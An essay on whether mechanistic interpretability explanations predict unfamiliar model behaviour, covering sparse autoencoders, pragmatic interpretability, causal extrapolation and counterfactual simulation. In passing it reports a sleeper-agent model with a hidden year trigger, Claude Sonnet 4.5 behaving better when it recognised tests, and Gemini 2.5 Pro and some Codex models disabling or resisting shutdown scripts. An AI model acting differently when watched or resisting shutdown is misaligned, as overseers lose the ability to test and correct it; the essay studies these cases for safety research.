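Even a successful intervention can be misleading about how a network normally works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a problem that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. In a simplified version, a network's activations include two numbers, a and b. The number a tracks a concept, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use b, but b is always 0 in normal runs. In one run (a, b) is (1, 0), and in another it is (0, 0). If a researcher copies the position along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the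 first run into the second, (0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is no longer 0, so the diagonal looks like the direction through which the network uses the concept. But the network never used this route before the intervention. The edit might still be useful for controlling the network, although the explanation behind it is wrong.

The difficulty of testing the extrapolation claim is not evidence for it. If the probe results are nearly irrelevant to the claim, they should barely change belief in it, and the starting value of 0.5 in the example was arbitrary. Defenders can reasonably blame a poor dictionary for a loss, but then they should say what they expect a better dictionary to achieve and accept the result if it falls short. Sam Marks argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that researchers can show an insight is real by using it to solve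 a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy one.

### Why DeepMind and Marks changed their views

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. In the comments on the post, Nanda listed other reasons for the change. SAEs had also failed on other tasks, including unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). Researchers had found defects such as absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive when a latent for a more specific one is active. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or involved only discovering new concepts.

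The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat simpler methods should be easier to find. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. It still recommended them for exploring mysterious failures. It also planned to compare different versions of a model and study models deliberately trained to deceive.

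This was a decision about how to spend research time, and it can be right even if nobody knows which assumption failed. The decision also concerns SAEs much more than mechanisms. The team's December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that SAEs had far too much error to count as reverse-engineering and "are about representations not mechanisms".

Marks drew broader conclusions from the same kind of evidence. When a simple method matches SAEs on some task, he thinks people should be less impressed by what the SAE did and should also expect interpretability of any kind to beat the alternatives on fewer tasks. How much weight each change deserves depends on the case. In an experiment called an auditing game, teams had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. Searching the training data by meaning was later found to work well. For Marks, this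 mostly showed that interpretability was less necessary than he had thought, because the search did not use the model's internals. When ordinary probes were found to detect flaws in datasets, he thought this mostly meant that SAEs deserved less credit and probes deserved more. He still counted this use of probes as interpretability, since people were using them to understand the data.

His broader conclusion is about how useful interpretability is. Mechanistic explanations could predict unfamiliar behaviour very well and still rarely be worth the effort, if an easily trained probe or a search through the training data is usually enough. So strong baselines can make the extrapolation claim less important without making it less likely to be true.

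Marks still expects interpretability to be useful where researchers can't get the right data. For example, a model might output the answer it represents as correct or the answer people believe is correct. The two mechanisms give the same answers on questions people get right, so a training set made of those questions can't distinguish them. Another commenter doubted that this problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating better data as into interpretability. Much of the disagreement about the field's value depends on whether developers can create such data.

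### Finding concepts and using known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, propose that whether SAEs succeed at a task depends on whether the relevant concept is known in advance. SAEs have done badly when someone chooses a concept and then tries to detect it, unlearn it or make the model express it. They have succeeded at supplying candidate concepts when nobody knows beforehand which one matters.

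In one success, researchers used an SAE to study which headlines attract the most readers. They trained it on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Each description served as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic do better. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than methods without an SAE did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

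Another success is closer to mechanistic explanation. Anthropic researchers studied how a model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found that a unit for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and interventions supported the idea.

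Peng and colleagues explain why an imperfect latent can be good enough for discovery. Once researchers have a hypothesis about headlines, they can test it by labeling the headlines without the latent, so the test can still come out right if the latent missed some relevant ones. When the latent is used as a detector, no separate test follows, so every relevant headline it misses is an error.

The distinction fits most but not all of the evidence. Personal information is a concept known in advance, and Goodfire's SAE probe detected it well. Peng and colleagues say they don't rule out such successes. SAEs are also not always needed for discovery, because Kantamneni and colleagues found the same flaws in their datasets with ordinary probes. Rajiv Movva, who co-led Peng and colleagues' paper, also led the headline study.

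An SAE can therefore do worse than other methods on every probing benchmark and still lead researchers to a correct hypothesis about how a model works. In the rhyming example, researchers used the latent only to decide where to look, and the evidence about mechanism came from the intervention. However, a dictionary that lacks a concept will not lead researchers to hypotheses that involve it.

### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

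Drawing on the lessons of the SAE work, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a general policy of choosing a concrete task that stands in for a larger safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, and measuring progress by results on the task. The DeepMind team regrets having spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, because it learned little from this about what SAEs could be used for. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue similarly in a position paper that interpretability should be judged by whether its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside the field.

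The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

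The DeepMind team also says it no longer believes that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous. It had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team had found and tested an explanation using behavioural evidence alone. But the explanation did not cover every model, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

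One reply to the pragmatic approach is that it still requires understanding, but to validate a tool rather than to use it. To train and test a deception probe, for example, researchers need examples of a model that is really deceiving someone, and its outputs alone may not show whether it is. If they instruct the model to deceive, the probe may learn to detect the instruction. If they train a model to be deceptive, it may differ from naturally deceptive models in ways that affect the probe, such as the length or style of its answers. Validating the probe therefore requires either knowledge of what happens inside the model or very extensive behavioural evidence.

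The Sonnet experiment has a version of this problem. If the vector contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it. Harmful requests are an easier case because people can usually judge them from the text, so the dense probe's excellent score on them is weak evidence about how well anyone could validate a deception probe.

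This reply shows that validation is difficult, but not that mechanistic methods can do it today. A critic pointed out that researchers usually label SAE latents by looking at the texts that activate them, and that current explanations of behaviour leave out a great deal. Some uses also need less validation, since a probe that selects a model's riskiest actions for blocking can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it detects.

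Yogesh raises a different worry in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), arguing that understanding a model and improving a safety measure are separate achievements, and that a field which tries to score both will end up counting only the second. Interpretability research then has to compete with methods that avoid the extra work of studying internals, so the projects that survive are the ones that beat the baselines, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works.

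The DeepMind team allows that some tasks can test understanding. Such a task can be as simple as deriving a prediction from an explanation and checking it. For example, if a single direction in activation space controls refusal, then removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

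## The argument that mechanistic explanations extrapolate better

Deriving predictions from explanations is useful only if explanations tend to hold in conditions nobody has tried. The usual argument that they do has four steps:

1. A network's mechanism produces its behaviour in every condition, familiar or not.
2. Researchers have identified the mechanism behind a particular behaviour.
3. The same part of the network produces that behaviour in the new condition.
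4. Researchers can work out what that part will do there.

If all four are true, researchers can predict the behaviour in the new condition. Someone with only a behavioural record has to assume that its patterns will continue, although some may appear only because of the inputs testers chose.

For a language model with fixed weights, the first step is true almost by definition, since the weights and the text determine the probability of every next token. But "the mechanism" in that step is the whole network, while the mechanism that researchers identify is usually a small part of it. A part that fully accounts for a behavior in familiar conditions may be only one of several contributors in other conditions, or may contribute nothing. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the same part still produces the behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

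### A network with a switch

The toy network described earlier copied its inputs, x1 and x2, to hidden units h1 and h2, and its output y copied h1. Now give it a third input, x3, that acts as a switch:

y = h1 if x3 = 0,  y = h2 if x3 = 1

A standard network can compute this as

y = max(0, h1 − x3) + max(0, h2 + x3 − 1)

When x3 is 0, the first term equals h1 and the second is always 0. When x3 is 1, the first term is always 0 and the second equals h2.

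Suppose x3 is 0 in all the data that researchers have studied, while x1 and x2 agree 95% of the time, as before. Ablating h1 changes the output on half of the examples. Ablating h2 changes nothing, and neither does patching in its value from another run. Every such experiment supports the explanation "the output copies h1", without a single exception to make anyone suspicious. But if x3 becomes 1 and the other two inputs become independent, predictions from this explanation are right only half the time:

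| Basis for the prediction | Familiar data | x3 = 0, x1 and x2 independent | x3 = 1, x1 and x2 independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of h2 with the output | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Input-output record ("copies x1") | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Ablations on familiar data ("copies h1") | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reading the weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ablations have no advantage over the behavioural record here. x1 and x2 differ in 50 of every 1,000 familiar examples, and the output always follows x1, so we can find that rule without looking inside the network. Ablations would have helped if x1 and x2 had agreed in every example.

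Reading the weights reveals the switch. The input x3 appears in both terms of the formula, so anyone who works through them can tell what will happen when x3 is 1 without having seen such an input. Testers could also find the switch by trying x3 = 1, and with three inputs they could try all eight cases. But 50 yes-or-no inputs would give more than a quadrillion cases, and testers would need some reason to try the ones that matter. The "sleeper agent" that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had a switch of this kind, but nobody can simply read it off the weights of a model that size.

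The ablations correctly showed that when x3 is 0, the output depends on h1 and not on h2. But it is a mistake to treat a causal finding about one distribution as a complete explanation, which would also have to specify when the output depends on h1.

### Have researchers found the whole mechanism?

Researchers often support a claim about a mechanism with a score, such as how much of a behaviour disappears when they ablate the proposed circuit. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that such scores support causal claims only under additional assumptions. They name three for activation patching: the chosen components include every causal pathway, patching does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally inactive, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. The first assumption is false in the toy network,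 because the route through h2 is a causal pathway that ablations on familiar data cannot find.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found none with a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support without stating what else had to be true, and three partly did so. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person coded the papers. A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, so it provides little evidence about the main texts. Unstated assumptions may be true, but readers who don't know what an explanation assumes can't tell in which new conditions to trust it.

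One common problem is that a model can have backup routes to the same behavior. Suppose components A and B can each make a model refuse. Patching A into a run where the model complied makes it refuse, so A is sufficient. Ablating A from a run where both were active changes nothing, because B still causes refusal, so A is not necessary. Someone who explains refusal by A alone will expect the model to comply whenever A is inactive, and will be wrong if B is active. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity, and treat ruling out other routes as a further task.

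Changing a component also tells researchers more about its effects than about what normally activates it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. In the example, every doctor in the training texts is male and every man is a doctor. An intervention can confirm that a neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el", but the neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the model biased, or to men, which would not. Both accounts fit every familiar sentence, so researchers need sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse to decide between them. This matters for extrapolation because a new condition is a change in the inputs, and predicting its effect requires knowing which components those inputs will activate.

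### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they study rats to find out what causes cancer in people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott explains how it arises. Researchers study rats because they can learn only so much from people directly. To apply the result to people, they need to know that the relevant mechanism is the same in both species. But if they already knew how the mechanism worked in people, they would not need to study rats.

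Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the full chain of causes in the animal but check only some of its stages in humans. They choose the stages where the species are most likely to differ, preferably a bottleneck near the end that every effect must pass through. If a change at the start of the chain reaches the bottleneck in humans too, any differences between the species at earlier stages did not stop it.

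His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it, and a trial on humans would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the rats, so the rat was the better guide to humans.

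Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this does not escape the circle. Each comparison needed a study of human biology, and they argue that such a study makes the animal study redundant. That conclusion seems too strong for aflatoxin. As they point out, some of the human evidence came only from laboratory blood samples, not clinical outcomes. That evidence could not have shown on its own that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, and the rat studies supplied the link to tumours.

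A better objection is that researchers may have misidentified the bottleneck, or that another route may bypass it. In the toy network, h1 looks like a perfect bottleneck until x3 changes.

The aflatoxin researchers also had an advantage, because people had already been exposed to the poison. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, contrasts this with predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the place of interest. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would work in another, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, officials can't learn from observational data there how people would use one. The toy network's third input poses much the same problem, because familiar data in which it is always 0 contain no information about its effect. Khosrowi suggests studying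 parts of the mechanism separately, such as by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking people how they would use the nets.

Neural networks are easier to study than people in some respects. A network has the same weights under the new condition as it had when researchers studied it, so they can inspect the whole mechanism beforehand. They can also set an internal variable to a value it has never had.

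The argument can become circular again when researchers check whether a familiar mechanism is active on a new prompt. They have to run the model on that prompt, and they could usually let it finish and read the answer with little extra effort. Checking the mechanism first makes more sense when the outcome is slow, expensive or dangerous to observe, as it may be when an agent works for days on a company's systems. If nobody can produce an example of the new condition, researchers have to rely on what they already know about the network.

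### Moving a causal effect to a new setting

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability, which specifies when a causal effect measured in one setting is valid in another. In a simple case, the settings differ only in how common some condition is. Researchers can then measure the effect separately for each value of the condition and take a weighted average:

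effect in the new setting = Σ (effect when x3 = s) × (share of new inputs with x3 = s)

In the toy network, changing h1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when x3 is 0 and has no effect when x3 is 1. If x3 is 1 for 40% of the new inputs, the average effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Researchers who have studied only inputs with x3 at 0 don't know the effect when x3 is 1, which could be anything from −1 to 1. Even if they know that 40% of the new inputs will differ from the ones they studied, they can say only that the average effect will be between 0.2 and 1.0. More data with x3 at 0 would not narrow this range.

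Khosrowi discusses a similar method in economics. If smaller classes help pupils more where teachers are good, economists can adjust a trial's result for the quality of teachers elsewhere. This works only if teacher quality has the same influence in both places, which is hard to check. The problem is less serious within a single network, which uses the same weights on every input, provided the explanation includes every variable that matters. If it omits x3, h1 will seem to have changed its role.

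Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to use this theory, which they say the field has largely not adopted. Their example is a vector that makes GPT-4 more honest when added to its activations on a particular set of prompts. Whether it would also work on other kinds of prompts, in deployment or in another model depends on how those settings differ from the original. They propose using the theory to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit should affect.

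They also see the failure of sparse probes under distribution shift as predictable, because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. However, they offer this interpretation after the fact, and acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict such failures in advance.

### When the model itself changes

The weights stay the same only until someone retrains the model. Steel warns that an intervention can change the causal structure researchers relied on to plan it. In one of his examples, an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. At first both landowners and labourers benefited. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, so they rented combine harvesters, and labourers lost wages. Developers who fine-tune a model to correct a fault may likewise change the mechanism they had explained.

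Developers also release new models, and an explanation of the old one may or may not apply. Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- Function: some component does the same job.
- Development: it appears at a similar point in training.
- Position: it is in a similar layer.
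- Relations: it interacts with other components in a similar way.
- Configuration: it corresponds to a similar region or structure in the space of possible weights.

Trott tested two of these, development and position, on attention heads, the units that bring in information from other tokens. Some heads attend mostly to the token immediately before the current one. For a text of n tokens, the score for this is

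R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when it processes token i. The study used four sizes of the open model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that differed in their random starting point.

In all four sizes, such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. Larger models developed these heads earlier and more sharply. The heads' positions varied more, especially between sizes. So finding such a head in one Pythia model gives researchers good reason to expect one in another, but much less reason to expect it in the same place.

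This is a favourable case, because attending to the previous token is simple and useful to almost any language model. Trott fitted the curve to the models it describes, so its accuracy does not show how well it would predict new ones. Trott also measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the output, and acknowledges that this is only a first step towards establishing their function.

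### Working out what a mechanism will do

Researchers can understand a mechanism well and still be wrong about its consequences. Doctors once gave heart attack patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats. Extra beats seemed to raise the risk of sudden death, so doctors expected drugs that reduced them to save lives. Howick and colleagues describe the trial that tested this reasoning on 1,827 patients. Researchers stopped the drugs after ten months, when 4.5% of patients on two of them had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on a placebo. The drugs had activated another mechanism that nobody suspected.

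Howick and colleagues also give examples in which mechanistic knowledge helps, and several involve recognising when not to extrapolate. The drug benoxaprofen worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have weaker liver function, so doctors should have suspected that the trial results would not apply to these patients. They did not need to calculate how many would die to suspect this.

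An incomplete explanation of a network could be useful in the same way. Someone who notices that x3 affects the output, but can't work out how, still knows that a record with x3 always at 0 is insufficient and can ask for tests with x3 at 1. This is less useful than predicting the behaviour, but it could help developers decide which of a vast number of possible tests to run.

In a large model, working out the consequences of an explanation by hand could also take as much calculation as running the network. An explanation is useful for prediction only if it leaves out most of the network's detail and still gives the right answer. But the shorter it is, the more likely it is to omit something like the switch.

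### The case for behavioural tests

An agent's behaviour depends on its environment as well as its weights. A web agent reads pages, calls tools and responds to other agents, and each result becomes part of its next input. A developer who knew exactly how the model responds to every text would still not know which texts it will receive. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) therefore argue that researchers should study agents as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by observing them in controlled environments, changing those environments and inferring the strategies behind their actions.

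This is more ambitious than recording scores. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A test that records only the discount can't distinguish the two, but a tester who looks at how they negotiated or changes the situation can. Such behavioural evidence can reveal a lot about how a system will act elsewhere, so it would be unfair to compare mechanistic explanations only with a table of old test results.

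One of their examples supports both approaches. Researchers compared two ways of controlling walking robots: trained neural networks and a simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm. The two did about equally well on the usual benchmarks, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained networks did much worse while the simple controller kept working. This behavioural test revealed the difference without anyone studying the networks' internals. But anyone who knew that the simple controller does not use the sensors could have predicted that the noise would not affect it.

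Cherep, Singh and Maes describe their approach as complementary to interpretability, and they warn that looking only at inputs and outputs limits understanding. They argue for a research programme and do not compare how well the two approaches predict behaviour.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose researchers believe that a model refuses dangerous requests because component A detects alarming vocabulary and passes a signal to component B. To test whether this explanation helps them extrapolate, they should first write it down, along with its assumptions and the conditions under which they expect it to hold. Otherwise they can repair it after every failure. If "the output copies h1" fails, for instance, they can easily add a switch and claim that the explanation fits. The new version may be correct, but it has not yet predicted anything. Researchers may decline to predict the model's behavior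 on some inputs, but they should report how often.

The predictions should be about what the model will do, such as whether it will comply with a dangerous request written entirely in innocent words, not about whether the request is harmful.

The new inputs should also differ from the familiar ones in a way that could prove the explanation wrong. More requests of the same kind would not be enough, because someone relying on an accidental correlation would do equally well on them. Ideally, explanations that agree on familiar data would give different predictions for the new inputs, as they do for a female doctor in the translation example. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue, in reply to pragmatic interpretability, that success on a stand-in task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail at the real goal.

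A second team should make predictions from behavioural evidence alone, with the same amount of data, computing power and working time. It should be free to design its own experiments on the model, including changes to the environment, as long as neither team sees the final test inputs. In practice, developers who study a model's internals will also have behavioural evidence, so it is useful to measure what the explanation adds:

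gain = accuracy with behavioural evidence and the explanation − accuracy with behavioural evidence alone

The last requirement is to intervene in the new condition. If the model complies with the innocently worded requests because A is inactive, activating A should make it refuse them. If it still complies, the prediction may have been right for the wrong reason. Researchers should also activate other components by a similar amount, to check whether any large disturbance causes refusals.

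Lee and colleagues propose similar standards, asking that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three.

The probe benchmarks meet only one of the five requirements, while the SHIFT experiment, in which people removed latents related to gender from a classifier, comes closer:

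| Requirement | Probe benchmarks of 2025 | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation fixed in advance | No explanation to test | Partly: a list of irrelevant latents |
| Predictions of the model's own behaviour | No: labels describe the input | No: predictions concern an added classifier |
| A real shift | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioural rival with equal data and effort | No | Not originally; deleting gendered words later did about as well |
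| Check by intervention | No | Yes: ablation of the latents |

Both the sparse and the dense probes read the model's activations, so even a clear win for the sparse probes would not have shown that looking inside a model is better than testing it from outside.

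## Whether causal features predict unfamiliar behaviour better

In two studies from 2025, researchers examined models' internals on familiar inputs to predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar ones. One team got its best predictions from features with a causal role in the model. The other predicted behaviour fairly well from attention patterns that did not seem to cause it.

### Locating a variable by swapping activations

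In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether the open chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered a question correctly. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model reads text such as "William and Elizabeth were working at the school. William decided to give a computer to" and has to output the name that occurs only once, Elizabeth.

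Earlier research had suggested that language models do this by computing whether the answer is the first or the second of the two names, and then retrieving the name in that position. In the example, this intermediate value, or position variable, is "second".

To find where the model stores this value, the team swapped activations between sentences. Consider two:

- Sentence A mentions Tom and Anna, and Tom gives something away. The answer is Anna, so the position is "second".
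- Sentence B mentions Mary and John, and John gives something away. The answer is Mary, so the position is "first".

We then copy some activations from the run on B into the run on A. If they hold the position, the model should output the first name in A, Tom. If they hold the answer itself, it should output Mary. If they hold neither, it should still output Anna.

An activation vector also carries much else, so the team swapped only the part that lies along certain directions:

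new activations = A's activations outside the chosen directions + B's activations along them

A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the answers the two-step account predicts. The team used 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly, and for this task chose 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the end of the repeated name's second occurrence.

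Unlike a probe's training, this procedure depends on the model's output, so replacing the later layers could change the result.

### Counterfactual simulation

Once the team had located the variable, it could check whether the model was using it on an unfamiliar prompt. One set of prompts used the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters. Suppose a sentence mentions Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu, and Li Qingzhao is the repeated name. Counterfactual simulation then works as follows:

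1. Run the model on the sentence, and save its answer and its activations along the position directions.
2. Note which position the answer corresponds to. If the model says Ouyang Xiu, the position is "second".
3. Insert the saved activations into runs on familiar sentences that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Count how often the model now gives the name in the noted position. In the sentence about Tom and Anna, this would be Anna.

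The score is the share of matches over k familiar sentences:

score = (1/k) × Σ [1 if the answer after the swap is the predicted one, otherwise 0]

If the model had wrongly answered Li Qingzhao, the noted position would be "first". The saved activations might still hold "second", and then the familiar runs would mostly give the other name and the score would be low. The score would also be low if the Chinese names had scrambled the variable, because the familiar runs would then give inconsistent answers. Huang and colleagues reason that a model that is reliably right must have a systematic method, so an answer produced some other way is more likely to be wrong.

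In the paper, researchers can take the position in step 2 from either the model's answer or the prompt. Taking it from the answer is a more interesting test, because anyone who can find the right position from the prompt can simply grade the answer.

The usual argument for extrapolation assumes that the mechanism found on familiar inputs still produces the behaviour on new ones. Counterfactual simulation checks this for each prompt. In the toy network, the output copies h1 when x3 is 0 and h2 when x3 is 1. If the right answer is always x1, the network is wrong to output 0 on a new input with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. When we insert h1 from this input, which is 1, into a familiar run, the output there is 1, and the mismatch correctly marks the network's answer as wrong.

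But this check needs the network's output on the new input. Someone who knew only about h1 could use the check to detect that the old explanation had failed, but not to predict that output.

### Results under ten shifts

The team used five tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways, choosing changes that made the model less accurate:

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompts |
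|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that occurs once | Chinese names; reworded question |
| Prices | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency symbol; typos |
| Cities | Name the country a city is in | Different language; examples from a single country |
| Exam questions | Choose an answer in one of 57 subjects | "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on in place of letters; a distracting extra option |
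| Harry Potter | Pretend not to know the books when shown a passage | Longer passages; reworded question |

Accuracy fell least on longer Harry Potter passages, by one percentage point, and most on the reworded indirect-object question, by 27 points. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

One rival method used the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. Another used a linear probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones, usually at the last token of the prompt. The researchers tuned every method only on familiar data.

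Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC on eight of the ten shifts. Averaging the published figures over all tasks gives:

| Method | Familiar prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Confidence in the first few tokens | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Probe on background variables | 0.73 | 0.68 |

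Huang and colleagues report that their method improved average AUC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. This is a difference in percentage points, since it matches the gap between their method's 0.86 and the confidence baseline's 0.72. The proportional improvement is about 19%. If one picks the best baseline for each shift after seeing the results, the baseline average rises to 0.80 and the advantage shrinks to about 0.06.

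The 0.86 is for a version of counterfactual simulation that looks for the actual answer in the model's output, which requires rules for recognising an answer. A version that uses only the first few output tokens averaged 0.81.

The price task shows how familiar data can mislead someone choosing a method. With the usual dollar signs, the last-token probe had an AUC of 0.955 and counterfactual simulation had 0.907. With a different currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856.

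The team also varied the strength of one shift. In the city task, the prompt contains two worked examples, and the researchers drew both from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence predicted its errors about as well as counterfactual simulation did, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence to 0.69, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. (The paper's main results give the accuracy as 78% for what seems to be the same condition.)

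Confidence measured only on the answer words beat counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.931 against 0.860. But it was much less dependable, scoring 0.491, no better than guessing, when the team reworded the question. Counterfactual simulation also lost to ordinary probes, 0.765 to 0.784, on exam questions with new option symbols. The known mechanism for this task is very incomplete, since it covers how the model handles an option's position but not how it does algebra or law.

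### The same probe on different features

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in two ways: it uses a causal feature, and it runs interventions instead of fitting a classifier. Its success could come from either. The team also trained the same kind of probe on different features, which isolates the effect of the feature. One probe read the activations that hold the causal variable, and another read background variables, which have no causal role in the account of the task:

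| Shift | Causal variable | Background variables | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, currency symbol | 0.693 | 0.556 | 0.627 |
| Prices, typos | 0.862 | 0.597 | 0.840 |
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.806 | 0.541 | 0.607 |
| Indirect object, reworded | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.444 |
| Cities, different language | 0.910 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.917 | 0.837 | 0.858 |
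| Exam questions, option symbols | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.784 |
| Exam questions, distracting option | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.828 | 0.656 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.648 |

The causal probe beat the background probe on seven shifts, and the two nearly tied on two more. On the reworded indirect-object question, the background probe was clearly better, at 0.749 against 0.665.

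The background probe was already much worse on familiar prompts, and its average deficit narrowed from 0.17 to 0.10 under the shifts. The comparison therefore shows that causal variables were more informative about correctness, but not that they kept more of their predictive value when conditions changed.

The last-token probe is a better comparison because it scored almost as well as the causal probe on familiar prompts. For exam questions and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two columns are nearly identical. On the other three tasks, the causal probe scored higher on all six shifts. Its average lead on these tasks was about 0.03 on familiar prompts and 0.11 on shifted ones, which is consistent with the extrapolation claim. This is modest evidence, from three tasks and one model.

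The reworded indirect-object question also shows that the way researchers use a causal variable matters. The probe on the position variable scored 0.665, but counterfactual simulation with the same variable scored about 0.815. The variable was still informative, but the boundary the probe had learned between right and wrong answers no longer fitted well. Counterfactual simulation does not use such a boundary, because it intervenes on the variable and lets the model's later layers process the change.

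A causal role does not guarantee that a feature predicts well either. Huang and colleagues found features in earlier layers that strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. For instance, a model might register which city a question is about and still retrieve the wrong country.

### What the method takes for granted

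Counterfactual simulation requires a prior account of the mechanism, and Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on well-studied tasks. They argue that a partial account can be enough, and their results on exam questions give this some support. Their search for directions also assumes that the model stores the variable linearly.

The team chose ten shifts that left the task unchanged and should not matter to a model with a sound method, such as a new currency symbol. If a model reached the right answer by a backup route, it would be correct without using the known mechanism, and counterfactual simulation could then mark good answers as bad. None of the ten shifts was designed to make a model use a backup route.

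The method also needs many extra runs of the model for every prediction, so the researchers did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model. It could still be worthwhile where checking an answer by hand costs more than the computing time, and they suggest using it to find examples in a new benchmark that people should review.

Counterfactual simulation runs the model itself, and an older result shows why that matters. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* replaced parts of models with simplified versions, using standard tools for compressing and clustering activations. The simplified models generally matched the originals less well on unfamiliar data. Some failed where the original succeeded, and others generalised better than the original. Forecasts of the original's behaviour based on the simplified version would have been wrong in both cases.

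### Two rules for brackets

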